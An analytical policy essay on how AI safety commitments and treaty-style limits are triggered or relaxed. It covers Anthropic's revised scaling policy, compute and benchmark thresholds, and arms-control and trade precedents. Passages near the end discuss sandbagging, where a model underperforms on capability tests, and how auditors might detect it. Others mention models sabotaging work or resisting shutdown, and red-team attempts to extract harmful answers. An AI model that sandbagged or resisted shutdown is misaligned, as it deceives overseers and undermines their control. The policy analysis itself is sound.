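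The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not use this clause for ChatGPT agent. The clause is a conditional trigger for relaxing requirements, but OpenAI both certifies that the conditions are met and decides whether to act, and nothing restores the old requirements if the other developer improves its safeguards.

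Google DeepMind's framework, which it revised in February and September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and lower alert thresholds that give warning before a model reaches them. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google added precautions and kept assessing the model, without concluding that it had reached the critical level. A drafter who expects ambiguous test results could copy this arrangement, because it gives the company something definite to do while it is still unsure whether a model has reached the critical level.

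In all of these cases, the companies could add the safeguards without giving up the model. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. The cases are much weaker evidence about what a company will do when obeying a trigger means falling behind competitors.

### What happened to the commitment to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outruns its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company activated ASL-3, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Neither statement made the commitment conditional on what other companies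 did.

In February 2026, Anthropic was approaching a second threshold, for models that could automate the work of its junior researchers. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

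The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards for future models are mostly in the industry list, and Anthropic does not promise to follow that list alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research:

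- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own protections match theirs.

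Suppose a rival is three months behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and the rival has not contained the risk. The 2023 commitment would have applied. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that neither duty covers, but the decision is now at its discretion.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The ambiguous test results had made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. The federal government had moved slowly. Some safeguards that the higher levels might need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were beyond any single company. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher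 levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. One commenter answers that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had never said that it depended on rivals adopting the same rules. The commenter also argues that people who can change a commitment at any time have not committed to anything.

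The published text supports Karnofsky on the narrow point, because Anthropic did keep the power to revise. But a power to amend is different from an escape clause. Karnofsky's early proposals for if-then commitments suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model, a condition an outsider could check. Anthropic instead used its general power of amendment to reword the pause commitment before anything had tested it. In the new policy, the company acknowledges that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

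### The threshold for automated research

The new policy also contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic reworded twice in five months. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, probably because of automation. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also count. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress, not double its researchers' productivity, since researchers who do twice as much work do not necessarily advance the field twice as fast.

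In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace of progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. If progress were slowing for other reasons, such as a chip shortage, AI tools could double the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been without raising the overall rate. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

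This version took effect on 8 July, one week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. The company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. Probably no one can measure AI progress that finely.

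Outsiders have little chance of settling the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it told the US securities regulator on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 10 November it stated in a document for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Companies that mislead investors face legal penalties,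 which may help to explain why the clearest statement appeared in an investor document.

The trigger took effect as written, but by then it required much less. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have continued training or deploying a model past its research thresholds without the required safeguards. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, AI analysis of detailed records of the company's own development work, better alignment testing and risk reports that outsiders review. A delay is compulsory only in the two situations involving competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead is unlikely.

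Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next model. Amodei described this as a proactive step, not a response to an incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors tolerate delays, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were spreading at the same time. The episode shows that a company may slow down when its policy doesn't force it to, but outsiders cannot plan around such a decision.

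In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold, even if it technically has not. If he is right, the thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people running the company, and a government that relied on the thresholds would be relying on those people.

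### If somebody else held the pen

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. These people may be careful and sincere, but the policy restrains the company they run. An outside author would remove that conflict of interest but could introduce others.

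If several companies wrote the trigger together, none could loosen it alone. A shared trigger would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment, because its rivals would have to stop too. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for an agreement among several leading developers, with rules on what would start or end a pause and who would oversee it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down.

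Companies that shared a trigger would still have to deal with ambiguous test results. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on suspicion alone, partly because the burden was manageable. Under coordinated pausing, one company's uncertain result could stop work at all of them. Companies with the most to lose would dispute the result, while a company that was falling behind might welcome it. The members could also agree to weaken the rule without giving customers or governments a vote.

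Governments have so far mostly let companies write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California and New York have begun to require developers to publish these frameworks, and the European Union has begun to set out the same expectation in codes of practice. California's law also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build a national framework on state laws like California's and New York's, and to strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

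A government can also act without stating any condition. In mid-2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the department cited undefined national security concerns. A company in that position does not know what it must fix to get the order lifted. Letting a government set the triggers helps only if it must also put its conditions in writing.

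A drafter can reduce the problem without choosing a single author. The party bound by the limits could propose changes, and an outside body would have to approve any that loosened them. Looser limits would not apply to a model already in training, while stricter ones could take effect at once. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 would not have covered Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to guard against more kinds of insider, delay the release, or convince the outside body that theft was a minor part of the danger, which it might well have done. The drawback is that a company could be held to a threshold that turns out to be wrong. If Anthropic was right that its 2023 rule on self-copying models was too strict, a slow or timid outside body could have forced it to spend heavily on protection that the capability did not require.

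## Choosing between a date, an event, a measurement and a judgement

When a model came close to one of Anthropic's thresholds, people at the company had to judge what the numbers meant, even though the thresholds looked like measurements. Anyone drafting a staged plan has to decide how much of this judging to allow, and that depends first on whether the trigger is a date, an event, a measurement or a judgement.

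A date is the simplest trigger. Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, and no company can bring it closer, but its arrival doesn't indicate whether the danger has passed.

An event is something that either has happened or hasn't, such as the opening of an inspection agency. Events are nearly as easy to check as dates and can mark real progress, although interested parties can stage or delay them.

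A measurement trigger is met when a quantity, such as the share of the world's AI chips under inspection, crosses a set threshold. It suits gradual change because drafters can set a series of thresholds. The parties need to agree on how to count the quantity, which is usually a proxy for something harder to count.

A judgement is a conclusion that a named body reaches after weighing evidence, such as a finding that a system is safe enough to release. The body can consider facts the drafters didn't foresee, but it can also yield to pressure, disagree internally, or take years to decide.

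### Seven ways to end a limit

Finke assumes an agreement that caps training compute, and uses four criteria to compare seven types of condition for relaxing the cap. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether relaxing the cap would be safe. Verifiability is how easily the parties can check that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is how much control each state keeps over its own affairs, and precedent is how much earlier treaties have used similar conditions.

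| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
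| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Extraordinary events" refers to a common treaty clause that lets a state withdraw if it decides that such events have jeopardised its supreme interests. "Preparedness" covers both technical safety results and government plans for problems such as sudden job losses.

The grades are Finke's own estimates, and some look generous. Finke grades the absence of incidents high on verifiability but concedes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. In one database, malicious actors accounted for 211 of the 370 incidents in 2025. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap would reveal little about the larger models that the cap forbids, so even a medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

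The global project also gets a high grade for verifiability. Anyone can see whether governments have set one up. But Finke takes the idea from Scher and colleagues, who want a project that proceeds "with due caution", and somebody would have to judge whether it was cautious enough.

Progress in preparedness is the only type with a high grade for accuracy, and its medium grade for verifiability depends on the test. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. Many succeeded on some of the ten test questions, but nobody succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Under a treaty that required that no tester succeed on all ten, the system would have counted as safe after the first trial and unsafe after the second.

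The grades for precedent are harder to reconcile with Finke's own survey of eight treaty regimes. Only three had a fixed term or a date for deciding on one, while the other five, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, have no end date. On that evidence, having no relaxation condition has at least as much precedent as a time limit. Koremenos's wider sample supports Finke's ranking, since most of the economic agreements in it have a limited duration.

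### Errors in the treaty record

Finke's account of the treaties also contains mistakes, one of which affects the argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Finke writes that Japan gave notice of termination at the end of a 24-year period, but the American government received the notice on 29 December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing, according to the US State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934). The treaty text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept the limits in force until 31 December 1936, and for longer only if no power had given notice two years before that date. Japan gave notice two days before that deadline, so the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

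Finke cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI. With the correct dates, the treaty still supports this, but less strongly. All five powers stayed bound for the minimum term, but the limits did not last beyond it, and Finke notes that several powers broke the treaty in letter or in spirit.

Finke also makes two smaller errors. Withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not six. The United States and Russia renewed New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, two days before it was due to expire in 2021, not a month before, according to Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. A drafter who sets a fixed term should expect governments to leave renewal until the last days.

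### Percentages by a date: chemical weapons

Finke's survey leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which combined dates with measurements. It immediately banned using or acquiring these weapons and gave states that owned them ten years to destroy their stocks. For the most dangerous category, which includes sarin, each owner had to destroy at least 1% of its stock within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten.

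According to the text on the website of the OPCW, which administers the convention, this order was meant to keep owners feeling no less secure while they disarmed and to give everyone confidence and experience early on. The 1% stage came a year after each owner's deadline for testing its first destruction plant, so it showed that the machinery worked with almost no loss of military strength. An owner could ask for more time at any stage, but a delay at one stage did not postpone the next. The final deadline could move by five years at most.

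Most of the owners needed the extra time. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) gives the figures. India and South Korea, with about 2,000 tons each, got short extensions and finished within them. Albania had only sixteen tons but overran its 2007 deadline, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Russia, with about 40,000 tons, and the United States, with about 28,000, both received the full five years, to 29 April 2012. At the end of 2010 Russia had destroyed 49%, just over the share originally due in 2004. The 2012 deadline could "in no case" be extended again, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

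The convention survived partly because the duty to destroy the weapons did not depend on the dates. Five months before the last deadline, the member states agreed what would happen if a state missed it. Under the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), each state that did had to finish "in the shortest time possible", name its own completion date, report its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council and receive visiting delegations. Inspectors kept checking the destruction, and the OPCW's head reported separately on what they found.

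Most other governments also blamed the delay on technical and economic problems, not unwillingness to disarm, according to CBW Events, a project that follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. They had evidence for this, because inspectors had verified the destruction of 90% of the American stock and 60% of the Russian by the end of 2011 (OPCW). But Iran wanted the members to call the delay non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short new deadline. The Executive Council did not consider the convention's penalties, such as suspending a member's rights, workable. Penalties against the two largest owners would probably have been hard to impose in any case.

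Governments could copy this timetable when they move AI chips into monitored data centres, starting with 1% to test the inspections. Two problems would be worse than they were for chemical weapons. First, the percentages apply only to what a state declares, so hidden chips would not be counted. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but acknowledged its chemical weapons only in 2003. Second, inspectors monitored the chemical weapons that remained in storage, so owners gained little by being late. Chips awaiting transfer could go on training models unless the plan required their owners to switch them off.

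The case also shows the difference between using a date as a deadline and using it as an expiry date. An owner that missed the deadline for destroying its weapons still had to destroy them, so a missed deadline can be survivable. If a limit on AI expires on a fixed date, it ends whether or not anyone is ready, which may not be survivable if the date comes too early.

### A date or a finding: the Iran nuclear deal

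In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), progressed through a series of named days, and its drafters used a different kind of condition to trigger almost every one.

Adoption Day in the Iran nuclear deal had a date as its trigger. The *Annex 5 Implementation Plan*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, set it ninety days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, or earlier if all parties agreed. It fell on 18 October 2015, and Iran began to scale back its nuclear programme.

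Implementation Day required a finding that Iran had taken a list of specified actions. In *Resolution 2231*, the UN Security Council asked the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to report as soon as its inspectors had verified them. Iran had to limit its uranium enrichment to 5,060 of its basic centrifuges and put about 11,000 others into monitored storage, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect*. The inspectors confirmed on 16 January 2016, ninety days after Adoption Day, that Iran had taken the required actions, and the first round of sanctions relief followed, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

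Under the Iran nuclear deal, Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day, or when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The IAEA had not reached that conclusion when the eight years ended, so Transition Day fell on 18 October 2023. By then the United States had left the deal, in 2018, and Iran had exceeded its limits. The EU was supposed to lift its remaining nuclear sanctions but kept them because of Iran's non-compliance, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

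The Iran nuclear deal's Termination Day was due on 18 October 2025, provided the earlier UN resolutions had not been reinstated (Arent Fox, *Iran Nuclear Timeline*, 2018). Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" mechanism for reinstating them in August 2025. Western governments therefore say Termination Day never came, while Iran, Russia and China say it did.

The condition for Implementation Day worked because inspectors could go through a list and count machines. The broader conclusion requires much more, since the IAEA has to be satisfied that Iran is hiding nothing anywhere. In an AI plan, "almost all chips are in audited data centres" can likewise be checked largely by counting, while "we're very certain that AIs are fully aligned" requires a judgement like the broader conclusion. A drafter should expect findings that rest on counting within months, and should not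 assume that findings that rest on such a judgement will ever arrive.

Transition Day was set for a fixed date or the IAEA's finding, "whichever is earlier", so the finding could bring it forward but not delay it. Some limits on Iran's own programme eased on fixed dates, with no finding required. After eight years it could start making a limited number of advanced centrifuges, and after ten it could install them at a rate set by its own plans. Iran would probably have rejected a deal in which relief depended wholly on the IAEA, since relief might never have come. But when the date came, the EU thought the situation did not justify relief and made its own judgement outside the agreed procedure. The American withdrawal had already damaged the deal, so this episode can't show how the wording would have worked if everyone had stayed.

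### A ban with no way out

Some opponents of superintelligence want a permanent ban, with no condition for relaxing it. Companies then couldn't aim their research at meeting a condition or stockpile chips for a known end date, and governments wouldn't need to argue about evidence that may never be good enough. If superintelligence is dangerous by nature, and not because safety research is immature, no later discovery would justify an exception.

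Permanent treaties are common in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and none has withdrawn, although Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a past violation. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is also permanent, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it. States seem to accept unlimited duration most easily when they do not much want what the treaty forbids. Advanced AI promises large economic and military gains, so the states whose signatures matter most would give up the most by signing.

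A permanent ban can also allow states to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, and the United States left it thirty years later under its extraordinary-events clause. Most permanent arms treaties have such a clause, so Finke's low grade for sovereignty seems too harsh for them. But a state that leaves this way doesn't have to show that anything has become safer. A government that came to believe it could build superintelligence safely would have no agreed procedure for making its case, and might withdraw. Advocates of a permanent ban can reply that any written exit invites lobbying, and that a government determined to build would find a way out of either treaty.

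A plan can make some rules permanent and others conditional. Governments could permanently ban AI designed to resist being switched off, which has little legitimate use, and still set conditions for relaxing a compute threshold, which also blocks useful models. Finke suggests that a limit on dangerous capabilities might need no relaxation condition, because it would catch only dangerous systems. However, it is hard to define those capabilities in terms that developers can't evade.

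### Writing the conditions later

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time the parties set up an organisation that proposes relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions need the parties' approval, because Finke fears that an organisation acting alone would set them too loosely or too strictly. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough. If the parties can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with a few months' notice.

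There is a good case for waiting to set the conditions. Nobody can yet write a convincing sufficient condition, and after some years under a cap, governments would know more about how well safety research progresses with smaller models. A state may also be more willing to sign if it keeps a say over the conditions.

Finke relies on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a precedent, but it does not quite fit, because its members negotiated without any limits in force. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted to escape the limits could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. The plan would then end on a fixed date, the type of condition that Finke grades low for accuracy.

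The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* records that in 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely. Ending the treaty was not one of the options, so a state gained nothing by blocking agreement in the hope that the treaty would lapse.

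An AI agreement that postponed its conditions could borrow this idea by naming in its first text the subjects the conditions must cover, and including a rough provisional condition that would apply until the parties replaced it. For example, the cap could stay until both governments' evaluators agreed that a model at the next level had resisted a year of open attack. The parties would probably think that condition crude, so each would have a reason to negotiate a better one. The organisation should also deliver its first draft in the second year rather than the fifth, so that governments can argue about it before the deadline gives one of them an advantage.

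### Combining the kinds

Suppose a cap has an end date five years away, and an expert body may also find that lifting it is safe. If the text contains the JCPOA's phrase "whichever is earlier", the cap ends after three years if the finding comes in year three, and after five if the finding comes in year nine. If the text is "not before the date, and only on a finding", the later of the two times applies, so the cap ends after five years in the first case and nine in the second.

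When a trigger relaxes restrictions on a dangerous technology, it is usually better to require both a set date and an expert finding, so that the restrictions end at whichever comes later. An early finding then wouldn't end them any sooner, which removes the reward for rushing the experts and gives others time to discover mistakes. Requiring the finding also means that people can't get the restrictions lifted just by waiting.

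This wording can leave a state under the limits indefinitely, so Iran would have had reason to refuse it. A second date can ease that worry without weakening the safeguard, because it guarantees the state a review but not a favourable result. The expert body must report by that date and, if it finds against the state, publish its reasons and what evidence would change its mind.

A trigger for tighter restrictions should work the other way round, so that either a measurement or a judgement is enough. New restrictions could begin when a model passes a compute threshold or when evaluators find a dangerous capability, whichever happens first. A developer that kept its training run just under the threshold would still face restrictions if evaluators found a dangerous capability.

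Measurements are also useful for deciding when a judgement is due. For example, an agreement could require the following:

> The cap may not rise before 1 January 2032. The expert body begins its review once inspectors have confirmed that 98% of declared chips are in monitored data centres. The cap rises only if the body then finds that models at the new level can be kept under human control.

Here inspectors can check the chips by counting, and the experts spend their time on the one question that counting cannot answer.

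## Choosing a measure that is hard to game

A government or company can meet a measured condition exactly as written and still change very little. Rich countries did this with textile quotas in the 1990s, and several European governments did it to qualify for the euro. The measures researchers propose for AI have similar weaknesses.

### Textile quotas

From the early 1960s, rich countries used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they agreed to end these quotas over ten years. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* (1994) required each importing country to return products to ordinary trade rules in four steps, lifting any quotas on them. The first step, in January 1995, had to cover at least 16% of the country's 1990 textile and clothing imports by volume. Steps of 17% in 1998 and 18% in 2002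 brought the total to 51%, and the last 49% followed on 1 January 2005.

Each step had to include something from four groups: yarns, fabrics, made-up articles such as curtains, and clothing. Within that rule, the importing country chose the products.

The percentages applied to a long list of products, many of which had never been under quota. Tang (2001), in *Issues related to the Implementation of the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing*, put these at more than 40% of each rich importer's 1990 volume. An importer could therefore reach 51% by counting all of them as freed and adding restricted goods worth about 11%. Figures for the United States in Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott (2006), *China’s Experience Under the Multifiber Arrangement (MFA)*, imply an unrestricted share of about 29%, which would still have covered the whole first step and most of the second.

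The United States began with products such as tents and life jackets, which it had never limited. GAO's *Textile Trade* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that virtually none of the goods the major importers freed in the first step had been under quota. According to Mayer's *Not Totally Naked* (2004), Canada, the European Union and the United States removed only 165 of their 1,271 quotas, about 13%, before the last day. The United States removed 57 of its 758. Tang found that, by volume, the United States had freed 19.5% of its restricted imports and the EU 21%, and that little of this was clothing.

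None of this broke the agreement, and the American government did not hide it. When it asked Congress to pass the agreement into law, it promised to leave the most sensitive products until the end. Its published schedule kept quotas on 89% of the restricted clothing until the final day, which importers and retailers called "the cliff". Norway, under the same rules, had removed all its quotas by 2001.

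Another part of the agreement was harder to evade. The remaining quotas had to grow faster after each step, and importers could not choose which quotas this applied to. Brambilla and colleagues give the example of a quota that grew by 6% a year before the agreement. Its growth rate would have risen to about 7%, then 8.7%, then 11%, more than doubling the quota in ten years. But a quota that started with growth of 1% a year would have increased by only about 16% over the same period.

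The final date also held, although industry associations campaigned in 2004 to keep the quotas until the end of 2007, according to UNCTAD's *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004). The textile agreement belonged to a larger package of trade deals, and changing it could have reopened the others.

In 2005, American imports of textiles and clothing from China rose by 40% in quantity. The United States then put new limits on 22 categories of Chinese goods until the end of 2008. DW's *EU, China Settle Textiles Row* (2005) reported that China also agreed to cap the growth of its textile exports to Europe until the end of 2007. China was an unusual case because it had joined the WTO only in December 2001, on terms that allowed such limits. Even so, UNCTAD had concluded before the quotas ended that the importers had missed their chance for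 a smooth transition.

### The euro

Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, a country that wanted to adopt the euro could normally run a deficit of at most 3% of GDP. When the ECB, the euro's central bank, assessed Greece in 2000, it gave the country's 1999 deficit as 1.6%. Greece adopted the euro the next year. The official figure later rose to 1.8%, and in November 2004 Eurostat (2004), the EU's statistical office, revised it to 3.4%.

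Two corrections account for nearly all of the difference. Greece had left out of its spending military equipment worth 0.86% of GDP and another 0.73% that it put into state-owned companies. Neither correction alone would have taken the deficit over 3%. Greece had made real progress, since the revised deficit was 6.6% in 1997 and 4.3% in 1998, but it had not met the condition. DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reported that Greece's membership was not in question.

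Eurostat had questioned the Greek figures far more often than any other country's and had published reservations about them several times. But each government compiles its own figures, and Eurostat had no power to audit them. The correction came partly because a new Greek government ordered an audit in 2004. In 2009, Greece sent Eurostat two different sets of figures within three weeks (European Commission, 2010).

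Other governments used accounting devices openly. For 1997, the year that decided who would join the euro first, Italy levied a "Eurotax" and, according to European Sources Online, planned to repay most of it after 1999. Momigliano and Rizza think that Italy's deficit would probably have exceeded 3% that year without temporary measures, which the treaty did not forbid. France received a large payment from France Télécom in return for taking over the company's future pension obligations. The Independent's *'Budget rigging' risks euro timetable* reported that the European Commission let France count the payment towards its 1997 budget, which infuriated German officials. Germany's finance ministry planned to cover a budget shortfall by revaluing the central bank's gold, but dropped the plan after the bank objected.

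Koen and van den Noord (2004), in *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, found that between 1993 and 2003 governments were more likely to use fiscal gimmicks when the deficit rules constrained them more. They also found that much of the fall in deficits before the euro was genuine. The 3% condition changed what governments did, but it was least reliable for countries close to the limit, where it mattered most.

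### Four faults and the cost of repairing them

If the party under a limit chooses what counts as progress, it will start with whatever is easiest for it. A drafter can prevent this by counting only progress on the things the limit restricts. Developing countries proposed such a rule for textiles before the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, Tang reports. Importers would have had to lift quotas on at least half the volume of restricted goods by January 2002. But a stricter rule makes an agreement harder to reach. The United States had originally wanted fifteen years to end its quotas, and Congress might have rejected a treaty that exposed most clothing makers to competition within seven years.

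A party that leaves the hard part until the end won't know until then whether it can do it. Each step can instead include some of the hardest items, as the 1% stage for destroying chemical weapons did. Freeing trade in tents and life jackets did not test whether countries could do the hard part. The drawback is that everyone has to give up something important at the start, when they trust each other least.

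Self-reported figures need an auditor who can inspect records and a second source that the reporting party does not control. Eurostat found, for instance, that the International Monetary Fund had higher figures for debts the Greek state had taken over than Greece had sent to Eurostat. Auditors see secrets, which will be a bigger problem for AI companies and defence ministries than it was for treasuries. Audits also do not prevent openly declared devices like Italy's Eurotax.

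The Eurotax worked because the test covered a single year. A test over several years would have exposed it, but only if it ran long enough to include the refunds. Dafflon and Rossi (1999) instead proposed strictly requiring governments to balance their current accounts every year. A longer test delays countries that have genuinely changed, and an annual test with no allowance for recessions would fail some of them because of bad luck.

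### Training compute

A cap on training compute uses an exact unit, but developers may still be able to choose which calculations to count. If the cap covers only the run that trains a model, a developer could stay under it by using an existing model to write a large amount of high-quality training text, then training the new model on that text with fewer calculations. Counting all the computing that contributed to a model, including the computing behind generated data and any other model that helped to train it, would prevent this. Developers would then have to keep records of all this computing, and inspectors would learn a good deal about their methods.

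Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap. At the threefold yearly improvement cited in MIRI's draft treaty, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold capability steady. As the cap fell, inspectors would have to monitor more ordinary research. Regulators would also have to estimate the rate of improvement, and the companies that know it best would have reason to understate it.

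### Benchmark scores

Regulators could instead measure what a model can do. Lifland and colleagues suggest a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, plus some private tests that companies cannot train for. But when a high score brings tighter limits, a company has reason to make its model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

They think auditors would probably catch a company that trained its model to underperform. The auditors could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and use other AI systems to search the company's work for evidence of the scheme. The search would work only if the company had acted deliberately. If a model held back without anyone intending it to, the company's records might look normal, and the auditors would have to rely on the extra training.

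Private tests require outsiders to have deep access to the company's most valuable models. They also cause trouble between rival states, since China could not easily accept a verdict based on American questions it was not allowed to see.

Combining many tests into one number creates another way to game the measure. In a simple average of twenty tests, a model that gains 30 points on the biological weapons test raises its overall score by only 1.5 points. A drafter can add a separate limit for each dangerous ability, so that crossing any one of them triggers the next phase. More limits will produce more false alarms, each of which could delay a harmless model.

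### Four ways to pace American companies

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for slowing AI development in the United States. They would start with the simplest and move towards options that are better if regulators carry them out well. They put more weight on the general designs than on exact figures, and would pilot the designs before relying on them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, and none to train new ones. The government could impose this with almost no preparation. But companies might stockpile training data for the day the pause ended, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Like the textile importers, they could leave a large change for the last day.

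The next option would let some development continue. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Each limit has its own loophole.

A company could have an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and then buy the data, and the computing would count as serving a customer. Lifland and colleagues would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Companies would lose a useful way of improving their products, and auditors would need almost as much access as an employee to check compliance.

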